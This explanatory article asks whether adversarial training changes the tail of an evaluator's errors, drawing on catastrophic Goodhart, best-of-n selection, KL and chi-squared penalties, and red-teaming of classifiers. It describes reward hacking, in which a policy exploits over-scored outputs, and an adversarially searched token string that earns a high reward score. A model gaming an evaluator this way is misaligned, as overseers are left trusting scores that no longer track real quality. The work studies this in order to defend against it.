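# Does adversarial training change the tail of an evaluator's errors?

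## What is an error of an evaluator, and when is its tail heavy?

Language models write far more than people can grade, so developers leave most of the grading to other systems. An *evaluator* is any system that scores or classifies a model's outputs. Developers use its scores to choose which answer a user sees and which behaviour training reinforces, but some of the scores are wrong. A few wrong scores do little harm until a search keeps whatever scores highest, because such a search will eventually find bad outputs with very good scores. How much harm this does depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger, a property statisticians call the *tail* of the distribution.

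Developers often try to fix an evaluator's errors with *adversarial training*, in which they search for inputs that the evaluator misjudges and train it on them. This clearly removes some errors. It is much less clear whether it changes how quickly the remaining errors become rarer as they get larger, only makes large errors rarer without changing that rate, or shifts them to inputs that nobody thought to try.

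### Evaluators and their uses

The best-known evaluator is the *reward model* used in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers start with a pretrained language model, fit a reward function to human annotators' judgements, and then train the language model to produce text that this function scores highly (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, *Catastrophic Goodhart*, 2024). The language model being trained is called the *policy*, a rule that gives each possible output some probability.

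In mathematics and programming, a *verifier* can often replace the reward model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on verifier errors, describes several kinds. An answer checker extracts the final answer and tests whether it matches a reference. An execution-based checker runs the response, for example a program against its unit tests. A model-based verifier is a language model that compares the response with a reference answer.

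Medical or legal advice rarely has one right answer to match, so developers use an *AI judge* to evaluate it. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a rubric breaks quality into separate criteria, a language model gives a yes or no on each, and a weighted sum of the verdicts becomes the reward. Judges can also produce the preference labels used to train a reward model, as described in the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026). *Judging the Judges* (2026) cites studies in which the position or length of an answer swayed a single judge, and in which scores varied with the random seed.

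A *safety classifier* judges only whether an output is harmful, and is often used as a filter. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues built one that screened one-sentence continuations of short stories and rejected those in which a character was harmed.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy, whereas *best-of-n* draws n outputs from a fixed policy, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score, as defined in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026). This selection still puts considerable pressure on the evaluator. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) calculates that with n = 64, the winner comes from the top 1 per cent of the score distribution about half the time. Benchmarks for reward models mostly report averages over the whole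 distribution. A defect in the top percentile barely changes those averages, but it can determine which outputs users get.

### True value, score and error

An output has a *true value* V, which is what it is actually worth, and the evaluator gives it a *score* U. The evaluator's *error* X is the score minus the true value, so U = V + X.

V is an idealisation. Plesner and colleagues describe an unattainable "oracle" that is always right and that human graders and strong models only approximate. V also depends on what one wants. *Checking the Checkers* gives the example of a correct answer reached through flawed steps, which has full value if only the result matters but should not be rewarded if the reasoning matters too.

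Suppose an invented rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for urging emergency care, 3 for asking about current medicines and 2 for plain language, and subtracts 6 for recommending an unsafe dose. Plesner and colleagues follow the convention of dividing the total by the sum of the positive weights, here 10, so the best possible score is 1. A fluent answer that recommends the unsafe dose and earns only the points for plain language has a true value of (2 − 6)/10 = −0.4. But the judge counts a vague closing line about "appropriate care" as emergency advice, counts a passing remark about medicines as a question, and misses the dose. It therefore gives the answer a score of 1, which is an error of 1.4. Best-of-n would prefer this answer to a sound one whose true value and score are both 0.8.

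Kwa and colleagues searched for strings of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) that the reward model Starling 7B-alpha scores highly. The best string scored 2.24, while ordinary replies from the chat model Llama 2-chat averaged 0.33. If the string was worth no more than an ordinary reply, its error was at least 1.9 larger than an ordinary reply's.

An evaluator *over-scores* when its error X is positive and *under-scores* when X is negative. For a verifier that only accepts or rejects, *Checking the Checkers* measures over-scoring by the false positive rate, the share of incorrect responses that the verifier rewards, and under-scoring by the false negative rate, the share of correct responses that it rejects. A search that picks the highest-scoring answer can miss a good answer that is under-scored or choose a bad one that is over-scored. *Before the Model Learns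 the Bug* (2026) ties false positives more directly than false negatives to *reward hacking*, in which a policy gains score while true value stalls or falls.

The terms are reversed for safety classifiers. Ziegler and colleagues called a continuation "positive" if it contained an injury, so the dangerous mistake was a false *negative*, a harmful text that passed as safe. In terms of V and U this is still over-scoring, so the tail that matters is still the right-hand one, where X is large and positive.

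Error rates are useful but incomplete. In one experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a verifier accepted wrong numerical answers if they fell within an interval around the right one. The researchers then halved the interval and placed all of it on one side of the right answer. The verifier now accepted fewer wrong answers at the start of training, but the models turned out worse, apparently because the reward pushed them steadily towards over- or underestimation.

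### The tail function

The *tail function* gives, for each number x, the probability P(X > x) that the error exceeds x. It falls towards zero as x grows, and the interesting thing is how fast. The yardstick is the exponential. An error is *heavy-tailed* if

e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0.

An error is *heavy-tailed* if its tail function falls more slowly than every decaying exponential. This means that the tail function multiplied by e^(tx) grows without bound for every t > 0, however small. Otherwise the error is *light-tailed*. An exponential error with mean 1 is light-tailed because its tail function is e^(−x), so the product stays bounded for any t up to 1. An error whose tail function is a power law such as x^(−2) is heavy-tailed, since the product grows without bound for every positive t.

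*The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, by Nair, Wierman and Zwart, proves that, equivalently, a distribution is heavy-tailed exactly when the logarithm of its tail function falls less than proportionally to x. On a plot of the tail function with a logarithmic vertical axis, an exponential tail is a straight line, a normal (Gaussian) tail bends downwards, and a power law flattens out. The textbook also notes that different fields use "heavy-tailed" differently. Some people mean only power laws. The definition above also includes the log-normal distribution, whose tail eventually falls faster than any power law.

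The classes differ greatly in practice. The figures below for the normal distribution are half the two-sided probabilities in John D. Cook's *Table of normal tail probabilities*, and the others follow from the formulas.

| Distribution of the error | Chance of exceeding 2 | Chance of exceeding 5 | Chance of exceeding 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 2.3 × 10⁻² | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ |
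| Exponential with mean 1 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹ | 6.7 × 10⁻³ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Power law x^(−2) | 2.5 × 10⁻¹ | 4 × 10⁻² | 1 × 10⁻² |

At 2, the probabilities in the three rows are within a factor of about eleven of each other, and a modest sample might not be enough to distinguish the distributions. But an error above 10 would occur about once in 100 random draws under the power law, once in 22,000 under the exponential, and once in some 10²³ under the normal distribution.

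The distributions also differ in how likely a large error is to be even larger. Given an error above 10, the chance that it is also above 11 is 83 per cent for the power law, 37 per cent for the exponential and about 1 in 40,000 for the normal. Under a heavy tail, a search that has found a large error therefore needs little more luck to find a larger one.

### Three complications

Real scores have a ceiling. In the rubric example, the score cannot exceed 1 and the true value cannot fall below −0.6, so no error can exceed 1.6. Kwa and colleagues note that any model that takes inputs of limited length also has a highest score, because it has finitely many possible inputs, and so has no heavy tail by the formal test. They therefore call an error effectively heavy-tailed if it takes large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range.

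This is a sensible reading, because what matters is the shape of the tail over the range that a search reaches, and the formal test concerns a limit that can be far beyond it. For the power law x^(−2) and t = 0.001, the product in the definition first shrinks, to about two millionths near x = 2,000, and only climbs past 1 when x is near 20,000. A tail can also pass the formal test for heaviness and do no harm in practice. Gui and colleagues simulated errors from a Student t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, which passes the test, and best-of-n kept improving true value up to n = 512, the largest number they tried.

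A second complication is that the same evaluator can have different tails for different sources of outputs. By convention, P(X > x) is defined over outputs from the *base policy*, the model that produces them before any optimisation against the evaluator. Kwa and colleagues found that Starling's scores looked roughly normal on replies from a Llama chat model, while the plots for sequences of random tokens were ambiguous and left room for a heavy tail.

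Optimisation then moves the policy away from the base. The usual measure of this distance is the *KL divergence*. For an optimised policy P and a base policy Q, it is the sum, over all outputs y, of P(y) · log(P(y)/Q(y)), measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows when P often produces outputs that Q almost never would. The high-scoring string that Kwa and colleagues found is an extreme example, with a log-probability of about −1,340 under the chat model, or one chance in 10⁵⁸². A policy that produced it 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise behaved like the base, would be about 13 nats away and gain only about 0.02 in average score. The string is therefore a large error that adds nothing visible to the tail. Sampling would never have produced it, but a targeted search found it in a thousand steps. The tail describes the errors that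 a search through the base policy's outputs will meet, and an attacker who builds inputs directly is not limited to those outputs.

The third complication is that the errors of a yes/no classifier have no size, since it either lets a harmful text through or doesn't. For these classifiers, the question about tails becomes how the probability of failure is spread over inputs. A small probability of failure on every harmful text can give the same average as near-certain failure on a few of them.

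### Adversarial training, red-teaming and threat models

Adversarial training means finding inputs on which a model does especially badly and then training it on them, often over several rounds. Ziegler and colleagues ran three rounds. In the first, people wrote deceptive examples by hand. In the second, a language model paraphrased those examples, and in the third, people rewrote texts with a tool that suggested promising word changes. After each round, people labelled the new examples and the team trained a new classifier on all the data gathered so far. Ziegler and colleagues say the method pushes a model to avoid catastrophic failures if the attacks cover the space of catastrophic inputs well enough, but nothing in the procedure ensures that coverage.

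*Red-teaming* is a deliberate attempt by people or programs to make a system fail. In the first round, for example, contractors could submit a text when they believed it described an injury and the classifier rated it almost certainly harmless. Red-teaming need not lead to retraining. Ziegler and colleagues propose also using it as a measurement, since very low failure rates are hard to observe directly. One can record how often a classifier fails on texts written to defeat it, or how long an attacker needs to find a new failure.

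A *threat model* specifies which attacks a defence is meant to withstand. Most research on image classifiers lets the attacker change a picture only slightly, within a fixed mathematical distance of the original. Ziegler and colleagues allowed any text. A threat model can also limit what the attacker knows; *Before the Model Learns the Bug* does not assume that the policy has access to the verifier's source code. A defence that is robust within its threat model may fail outside it. For a reward model in training, the attacker is usually the policy. The policy has no hostile intent, but training may push it towards any text that happens to earn reward. This threat model is hard to write down and even harder to cover with examples.

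### Where the question comes from

The link between tails and alignment goes back to *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas, 2023), a post by Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa on the forum LessWrong. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The post analyzes when this does real damage. Its main example is a plan to have an untrusted AI write proposals for making AI safe, which people rate, keeping those with the highest ratings. Here, V is the quality of a proposal and X is the raters' error.

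Thomas and Kwa argue that when quality (V) and the raters' errors (X) are independent and selection is very strong, the outcome depends on their tails. If quality is light-tailed, the errors must not be heavy-tailed. If quality is heavy-tailed, the errors must not have a much heavier tail than quality does. Nobody knows the tail of V, so it is safest to make X light-tailed. They conclude that, to the extent that the model is accurate, a large part of alignment reduces to "finding a classifier with light-tailed errors" that can judge complicated plans and is not itself dangerous. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also proved that the law depends critically on the tail of the gap between goal and measure.

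Thomas and Kwa's post treats optimisation as keeping only outputs above some score, and it assumes that errors are independent of value. They say that both assumptions are false in real life. Ambitious plans probably vary more in value and are also harder to judge, though a formal proof can be excellent and easy to check. The post's conclusion relies heavily on independence. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) constructs a case in which error and value depend on each other and a somewhat lighter power-law tail makes true value collapse *faster*. A light tail is therefore reasonable to want in an evaluator, but it is not a guarantee. Thomas and Kwa did not say how to get one. Adversarial training is an obvious candidate because it targets large errors directly.

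## Why does the shape of the tail matter once outputs are chosen by score?

Over-scoring and under-scoring roughly cancel when outputs are picked at random, but an output picked for its high score is more likely to be one the evaluator over-scored. Whether that output is also good depends on the selection method and on how the tail of the error compares with the tail of true value. Researchers have proved results for reinforcement learning with a KL divergence penalty, for keeping every output above a threshold, and for best-of-n.

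### Training with a penalty on KL divergence

When developers train a policy on a reward model's scores, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy. Training then maximises

E[U] − β · KL(P‖Q),

where P is the policy in training, Q is the base policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. The hope is that the reward model is accurate on outputs like the base policy's, and that the penalty keeps the policy close to them.

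Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL budget does not limit the average score when the base policy's scores are heavy-tailed. For any target M, however high, and any budget, however small, some policy within the budget has an average score above M.

The proof builds such a policy. Take the base policy's average score as zero, and choose a constant c larger than M and a high threshold t. Raise the probability of every output that scores above t, all by the same factor, until together they have probability c/t, and shrink the probabilities of the rest to make room. The boosted outputs all score above t, so they contribute at least (c/t) · t = c to the average, whatever t is. The KL divergence is roughly

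(c/t) · log[(c/t) / P(U > t)],

the share of boosted outputs times the logarithm of the boost. Once t is larger than c, this is at most (c/t) · (−log P(U > t)). Under a heavy tail −log P(U > t) grows more slowly than t. The divergence therefore shrinks to zero as t rises, while the gain of c remains.

With c = 10, the costs in nats work out as follows.

| Tail of the base policy's scores | KL cost at t = 1,000 | KL cost at t = 100,000 |
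|---|---|---|
| Power law x^(−3) | 0.15 | 0.002 |
| Exponential with mean 1 | 9.9 | 10 |
| Standard normal | 5,000 | 500,000 |

Under the power law with t = 100,000, the policy writes like the base policy 9,999 times in 10,000 and otherwise produces a text with an enormous score. A language model writes token by token, so Kwa and colleagues also have to show that a real policy can behave this way. It can, because adding a given token to a text always produces the same longer text, and the score depends only on the finished text. Any distribution over finished texts can therefore be produced by some way of choosing tokens.

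Within a fixed KL budget, the average of a light-tailed quantity can rise only by a limited amount, which goes to zero with the budget. (Raising the average by 10 takes at least 50 nats for the standard normal and 7.6 for the exponential.) If true value is light-tailed and errors make the scores heavy-tailed, some policies therefore have a tiny KL divergence, an enormous average score and no more true value than the base policy, a result called *catastrophic Goodhart*.

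In the discussion of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, one reader objected to the word "catastrophic", arguing that a policy no better than the base policy has only wasted effort. The authors replied that they had in mind "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network completely loses one skill while learning another. They added that a model whose alignment training achieved nothing is a bad outcome for its developer.

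The theorem proves that such policies exist but doesn't prove that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed β the score and the KL divergence will more likely grow together, possibly along with true value. They worry more about a cap on KL divergence. Suppose a policy can vary the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits an error and how extreme the exploited errors are. Under the cap, it can exploit more extreme errors only if it exploits them less often or gives worse ordinary answers. Once the average score is large, worse ordinary answers reduce it much less than exploiting errors less often does, so quality falls first. A ceiling on scores would rule out unbounded gains, but it can distort the goal when true value is heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards has no incentive to avoid enormous losses.

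The penalty works as intended when errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. The best policy for a given β multiplies each output's probability by e^(U/β) and rescales. Since U = V + X, this factor is e^(V/β) · e^(X/β). Because X is independent of V, the e^(X/β) term doesn't affect the distribution of true value, which shifts as if the developer had trained on V with the same β. As β falls towards zero, average true value rises without limit, provided V has no upper bound.

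Large errors alone do no harm in this setting. Suppose the true value V and the error X are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variances 1 and 4. At β = 1, the best policy has an average true value of 1 and an average error of 4. At β = 1/2, these averages are 2 and 8. Errors make up four fifths of the average score at every β, but the average true value still rises as β falls.

### Keeping everything above a threshold

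The result does not depend on KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues also study a simpler kind of optimisation, which picks a random output from those that score at least t. They examine how the average true value, E[V | X + V ≥ t], changes as t rises.

If X is heavy-tailed enough, the average true value falls back to E[V], the average for unselected outputs. The proof requires X and V to be independent and X to be *subexponential*, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. Subexponential means that when the sum of two independent draws of X is very large, one of them almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it. The tail of V must also be lighter than the tail of X by more than a factor of t. If instead P(X > t + 1) becomes negligible compared with P(X > t) as t grows, as it does for normal errors, the average true value rises without limit for any independent V with a finite mean and no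 upper bound.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains the difference by comparing the ways a high total can arise. Suppose the true value V and the error X have the same distribution and add up to 10. If both are standard normal, the joint density is proportional to e^(−50) when one of them supplies the whole 10, and to e^(−25) when each supplies 5. The even split is far more likely, so a high score comes with some true value. If both densities are instead proportional to e^(−√|x|), one large term gives e^(−3.2) and an even split gives e^(−4.5), so the total tends to be nearly all value or nearly all error. If the error has the heavier tail, error nearly always supplies most of the total once the threshold is high enough.

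For densities proportional to e^(−|x|^c), the change comes at c = 1, the exponential, where one term of 10 and two terms of 5 are equally likely because both give e^(−10).

### Best-of-n and its three regimes

For best-of-n there is an exact formula. Let u be an output's score quantile, so that an output at u = 0.99 outscores 99 per cent of the base policy's outputs. Let v(u) be the average true value of outputs at that quantile. The average true value of the winner among n outputs is then

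∫₀¹ v(u) · n·u^(n−1) du.

An output at score quantile u wins if the other n − 1 all fall below it, which has probability u^(n−1), and any of the n outputs could be the winner. From this known identity, Gui and colleagues conclude that only the ranking of the scores matters, so stretching or squeezing the scale changes nothing. They also conclude that more samples can lower true value only if v(u), the average true value at quantile u, falls somewhere. As n grows, the very top quantiles get more weight. If v(u) rises to a single peak and then falls, the true value of best-of-n does the same as n grows, so one can stop at the first n at which another sample no longer helps.

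What v(u) does at the top depends on the errors. Gui and colleagues assume that true value has a maximum and that errors are independent of it, and find three regimes as n grows:

- With normal errors, the winner's average true value approaches the maximum.
- With Laplace errors, whose density falls exponentially on both sides, it approaches a plateau between the base policy's average and the maximum.
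- With heavy-tailed errors, such as a power law or a log-normal, it returns to the base policy's average. A mixture in which only a few errors come from a power law has the same limit.

In the simplest case, right answers are worth 1, wrong answers are worth 0, and the two are equally common. An answer that scores s is either right with an error of s − 1 or wrong with an error of s. The odds that it is right are the error density at s − 1 divided by the error density at s.

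| Density of the error | Odds of being right at a score of 10 | At a score of 100 | Share right in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 13,000 to 1 | 10⁴³ to 1 | 100% |
| Laplace with scale 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| Power-law tail x^(−3) | 1.5 to 1 | 1.04 to 1 | 50% |

Under the power law, an error of 100 is nearly as likely as an error of 99, so an extreme score provides almost no information about whether the answer is right.

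Getting close to these limits can take a very large n. With normal errors and a continuous range of true values, the gap to the maximum shrinks like 1/√(log n), so halving it means going from n samples to about n⁴. With Student t errors, the gain over random choice eventually shrinks roughly like n^(−1/ν), where ν is the number of degrees of freedom. A smaller ν means a heavier tail. At n = 512 this factor is about 0.08 for ν = 2.5 but 0.81 for ν = 30, which is why errors with 30 degrees of freedom did no harm in the simulations. In the example with right and wrong answers, Gui and colleagues calculate that the best n is 5 for ν = 1, 11 for ν = 3 and between 22 and 24 for ν = 5. The size of the errors barely changes the best n and mainly affects how much selection gains up to that point.

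The Laplace plateau settles the borderline case of exponential tails, which neither threshold theorem covers. An exponential tail is light by definition, and a KL budget limits how far exponential errors can raise the score. But one theorem requires subexponential errors, and exponential errors are not subexponential, despite the name. The other requires P(X > t + 1) to become negligible relative to P(X > t) as t grows, and for exponential errors it stays a fixed fraction.

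The result for a relaxed KL penalty has the same gap, although Kwa and colleagues state it for all light tails. With Laplace errors of scale b, the factor e^(X/β) has an infinite average once β is b or less, so no best policy exists and β cannot fall to zero as the theorem requires. As β falls towards b, average true value approaches

E[V·e^(V/b)] / E[e^(V/b)],

which is exactly the plateau that Gui and colleagues find for best-of-n. An exponential tail thus escapes catastrophic Goodhart, because selection still gains something, but the gain has a limit that harder optimisation cannot pass. Someone who wants true value to keep rising needs errors with a tail lighter than every exponential.

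### "Heavy" depends on the optimiser

The usual definition of a heavy tail suits KL divergence particularly well. For any λ > 0, the average error under a policy P satisfies

E_P[X] ≤ (KL(P‖Q) + log E_Q[e^(λX)]) / λ.

The bound is useful only if the *exponential moment* E_Q[e^(λX)] is finite for some λ > 0, and for a heavy-tailed error it is infinite for every such λ. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) aim to avoid this obstacle in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. The KL divergence can stay small even when rare, extreme events dominate the average error, because it averages only the logarithm of how much more likely the policy makes each output.

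The *chi-squared divergence* charges for the square. It is the average of (P/Q)² over the base policy's outputs, minus 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

E_P[X] − E_Q[X] ≤ √(Var_Q(X) · χ²(P‖Q)).

The chi-squared bound on the average error requires only that the errors have finite variance. Take errors with the tail x^(−3), whose variance is 0.75. The policy that boosts errors above 1,000 to a probability of 1 per cent has a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000. With a chi-squared budget of 1, no policy could raise the average error by more than 0.87. A chi-squared limit can therefore control these errors even though a KL limit does not. If the tail is x^(−2), the variance is infinite and the inequality does not limit the average error.

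In the discussion of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a co-author cites a related theorem by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, presented in 2025. If score and true value have at least some minimum correlation under the base policy, limiting the new policy's chi-squared divergence from the base policy bounds the gap between score and true value after optimisation. But this limit also prevents the new policy from making anything vastly more likely than it was before, so the approach probably helps only when the base policy can already do what one wants.

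Zhang and colleagues extend the idea to the *Rényi divergences*, a family indexed by an order, where order 1 is the KL divergence and order 2 is log(1 + χ²). If the tail function of the errors falls at least as fast as e^(−(x/K)^θ), up to a constant, then limiting a Rényi divergence of order above 1 keeps the average score finite. This holds even when θ is below 1 and the tail may be heavy. In their experiments, higher-order penalties also kept the score closer to true value than a KL penalty did, both with artificially heavy tails and with attacks on the reward model's input tokens.

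Best-of-n can make no output more than n times as likely as it was under the base policy, because the density n·u^(n−1) never exceeds n. So if the average size of the errors is finite, the winner's average error is finite too, however heavy the tail. With continuous scores, the density also gives the divergence from the base policy. For n = 64, the KL divergence is log 64 − 63/64, or about 3.2 nats, and the chi-squared divergence is 64²/127 − 1, or about 31. Best-of-64 therefore cannot raise the average error by more than about 5.6 standard deviations. Under a heavy tail, some other policy with the same KL divergence from the base policy could raise it by any amount.

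The tail still affects how quickly the winning score grows with n. Zhang and colleagues show that the score grows at most like (log n)^(1/θ), up to a constant. Going from n = 10 to n = 1,000 triples log n, so this bound rises by a factor of 1.7 for a normal-like tail (θ = 2), 3 for an exponential one (θ = 1) and 9 for θ = 1/2. But a finite average error for every n doesn't guarantee good outputs, because heavy-tailed errors can satisfy that condition and still bring best-of-n back to the base policy's average true value as n grows.

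*Best-of-Tails* (2026) uses "heavy" in a different sense, to mean that many outputs score close to the maximum. This definition doesn't compare scores with true value, and because scores can't exceed 1, every such distribution is light-tailed in the usual sense.

### When errors depend on true value

Most of the reassuring results, including those in which light tails let true value keep rising, assume that errors are independent of true value. The construction that gains unbounded score with almost no KL divergence does not need this assumption.

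If the evaluator's errors are independent of true value, an output with higher true value needs a smaller positive error to reach a given score, so selecting for high scores favours better outputs or, at worst, has no effect. Independent errors therefore cannot explain an optimised policy that is worse than random choice.

A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* thought the assumption implausible. The reviewer argued that measures usually fail because optimisation reaches a new domain where they no longer track the goal, and errors of this kind would look nothing like independent noise. Smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but not in a world where lifelike models of people far outnumber real people. Expert judges can usually recognise a good research proposal, but perhaps not when a proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation.

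When another commenter on the post questioned the independence assumption, the authors granted that it is strong but defended it as a toy model. They argued that what makes a proposal irrationally persuasive, such as sophisticated words or an optimistic tone, may have little to do with whether the plan works. They explained why they made the assumption in their reply to the reader who disliked the word "catastrophic". They had wanted to study *regressional* Goodhart, in which selecting for value plus noise also selects for noise, and found it interesting that this can go badly even when errors are independent. They considered *extremal* Goodhart, in which optimising hard for one goal is bad for another, "overall more important".

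Kwa and colleagues later moved further towards the reviewer's position. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton had shown in 2023 that optimising hard against a small reward model can reduce true value. The open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared to be light-tailed, and light-tailed independent errors would have prevented such a fall. By elimination, they think dependence explains it, but they mention two other possibilities. A better search might find heavy tails in the open models, or the models in the 2023 experiments might have had heavier tails than the open ones. Simple examples show, however, that dependence can cause failure even without a heavy tail.

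In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true value V is standard normal, and the evaluator's errors are normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. The evaluator is unbiased at every level of true value and perfectly accurate on the best outputs. That accuracy causes the problem, because an excellent output can score 10 only if V = 10, ten standard deviations above the mean. A mediocre output with V = 1 can reach the same score with an error of 9, which is only 4.5 standard deviations. High scores therefore come almost entirely from mediocre outputs.

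The limit of average true value is 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because among the mediocre outputs selection still favours those with V close to 1. Their point still holds. If the evaluator made errors of the same size on excellent outputs too, true value would rise without limit. In the independent case, then, success depends on the evaluator over-scoring good outputs as much as it over-scores bad ones.

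Gui and colleagues prove a more general result for normal errors whose standard deviation σ(v) depends on the output's true value v. As n grows, the true value of the output chosen by best-of-n converges to the v with the largest σ(v). This happens because the log density of a score s from an output of value v is roughly −(s − v)²/(2σ(v)²). For large s, the term −s²/(2σ(v)²) dominates, so a difference in spread eventually outweighs any difference in value. If bad outputs have the noisiest scores, best-of-n therefore ends up doing worse than random choice, even though the errors have no heavy tail.

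Suppose right and wrong answers are equally common and their scores are normally distributed, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for right answers, and mean 0 and standard deviation 1.2 for wrong ones. An answer that scores 3 is then 3.7 times as likely to be right as wrong, but an answer that scores 10 is about 270 times as likely to be wrong as right.

Simulations confirm the effect at realistic sample sizes. When Gui and colleagues made errors more variable for worse outputs, the true value of the output chosen by best-of-n began to fall before n = 512 in four of six settings, and in the worst of these it fell below that of a random choice. One of the four settings had a rank accuracy of 0.83, so an evaluator can order outputs well overall and still choose badly among those it scores highest. When errors were more variable for *better* outputs, true value was still rising at n = 512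 in all six settings.

Yano and colleagues estimate when the turn comes for problems with right and wrong answers. They treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. The largest of n normal draws with mean μ and standard deviation σ is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n). Setting this equal for right and wrong answers gives

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

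Here μ_c and σ_c are the mean and standard deviation of correct answers' scores, and μ_w and σ_w are those of wrong answers' scores. The formula applies when correct answers score higher on average (μ_c > μ_w) but wrong answers' scores vary more (σ_w > σ_c). The accuracy of best-of-n then rises at first, because a correct answer usually scores highest when n is small, but eventually falls towards zero as n grows.

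n* is extremely sensitive to the difference in spread. With a difference of 1 between the means and σ_c = 1, n* is about 270,000 for σ_w = 1.2, about 260 for σ_w = 1.3 and 7 for σ_w = 1.5. It approximates the n at which the highest-scoring wrong answer scores as high as the highest-scoring right one, but accuracy may peak at a different n. The approximation also ignores how common right answers are.

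Dependence is less dangerous in the case Majka and El-Mhamdi consider, where value and error are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c. Average true value above a high threshold m is then approximately m · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c), which keeps rising with m as long as a + c is positive. They guarantee this by assuming that true value varies more than the error. Since a + c is also the covariance between score and true value, selection backfires here only if the evaluator gives worse outputs higher scores on average, which an ordinary accuracy test would reveal. Such a test is much more likely to miss a difference in spread between good and bad outputs.

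In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, a lighter power-law tail does more harm, also because of how errors depend on value, with large errors falling mostly on nearly worthless outputs. If the tail function of the error falls like x^(−a), the average true value of outputs scoring above the threshold m falls like m^(−a). A lighter tail has a larger a, so average true value falls faster as m rises.

Gui and colleagues give a criterion for right and wrong answers that assumes neither independence nor a particular tail shape. It depends on how one ratio behaves as the score rises: the density of scores among right answers divided by the density among wrong answers. If this ratio grows without limit, best-of-n approaches perfect accuracy. If it tends to 1, accuracy returns to that of the base policy, and if it tends to 0, best-of-n almost always chooses wrong answers. The tail of all the errors taken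 together does not determine this ratio, and a heavy tail can be harmless if it belongs to the right answers. When Yano and colleagues scored real answers with several reward models, right answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers often had the larger variance.

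## Which properties of a tail could adversarial training change?

If attacks on an evaluator turn up large errors and its developers train it on them, the new evaluator's errors can differ from the old one's in four respects:

- *Tail weight*: large errors become rarer, but those that remain are as large as before.
- *Scale*: every error shrinks by the same factor.
- *Tail class*: the tail function decays in a different way, for example exponentially instead of as a power law.
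- *Location*: large errors vanish from the kinds of input in the training data and appear on others.

A made-up example makes the first three properties easy to compare. Suppose 999 in 1,000 errors come from a standard normal distribution and the rest from a power law, for which the probability of an error larger than x is x^(−2) when x is at least 1.

| Errors | Chance of exceeding 2 | Chance of exceeding 5 | Chance of exceeding 20 |
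|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.3 × 10⁻² | 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Power-law errors 100 times rarer | 2.3 × 10⁻² | 6.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| All errors half as large | 9.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Power-law errors become exponential with mean 1 | 2.3 × 10⁻² | 7.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻¹² |

Changing the tail's class is by far the best repair for errors above 20, but it leaves ten times as many errors above 5 as making the power-law errors rarer does. So a developer whose search never reaches errors of 20 may have little reason to care about the class.

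Weight and scale are also hard to tell apart when the tail follows a power law. If the chance of an error exceeding x is proportional to x^(−2), halving every error has the same effect on the tail as making large errors four times rarer. Under a standard normal distribution, halving every error cuts the chance of exceeding 5 from 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ to 8 × 10⁻²⁴, which no plausible reduction in the frequency of large errors could match.

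The table doesn't show a change of location, because each row describes a single source of outputs. Such a change can only be seen by comparing tail functions for at least two sources, such as the base policy and an attacker.

### What the min-max objective guarantees

The most direct reason to expect a new tail class is that adversarial training targets the worst case. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as the problem

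min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, x is an input with the correct label y, and S is the set of changes that the threat model allows. The inner maximisation searches for the allowed change that raises the loss most, and the outer minimisation trains the network on the result. If the whole expression is close to zero, the loss is small for every allowed change, so practically no allowed attack works. If no error can exceed some bound B, the tail function is zero beyond B, which is a stronger guarantee than any tail class gives.

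That guarantee covers only changes in S, and it weakens quickly when the expression is not close to zero. The expression takes the worst loss for each input and averages it over inputs, and a small average limits the tail only loosely. Suppose the loss is the squared error and its average worst value is 0.01. By Markov's inequality, at most 1 per cent of inputs can have a worst error above 1, and at most 0.01 per cent can have one above 10. This bound is a power law, so a small average is compatible with a heavy tail. In practice, the average was not close to zero either. The best network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, classified only 46 per cent of images correctly under their strongest attacks.

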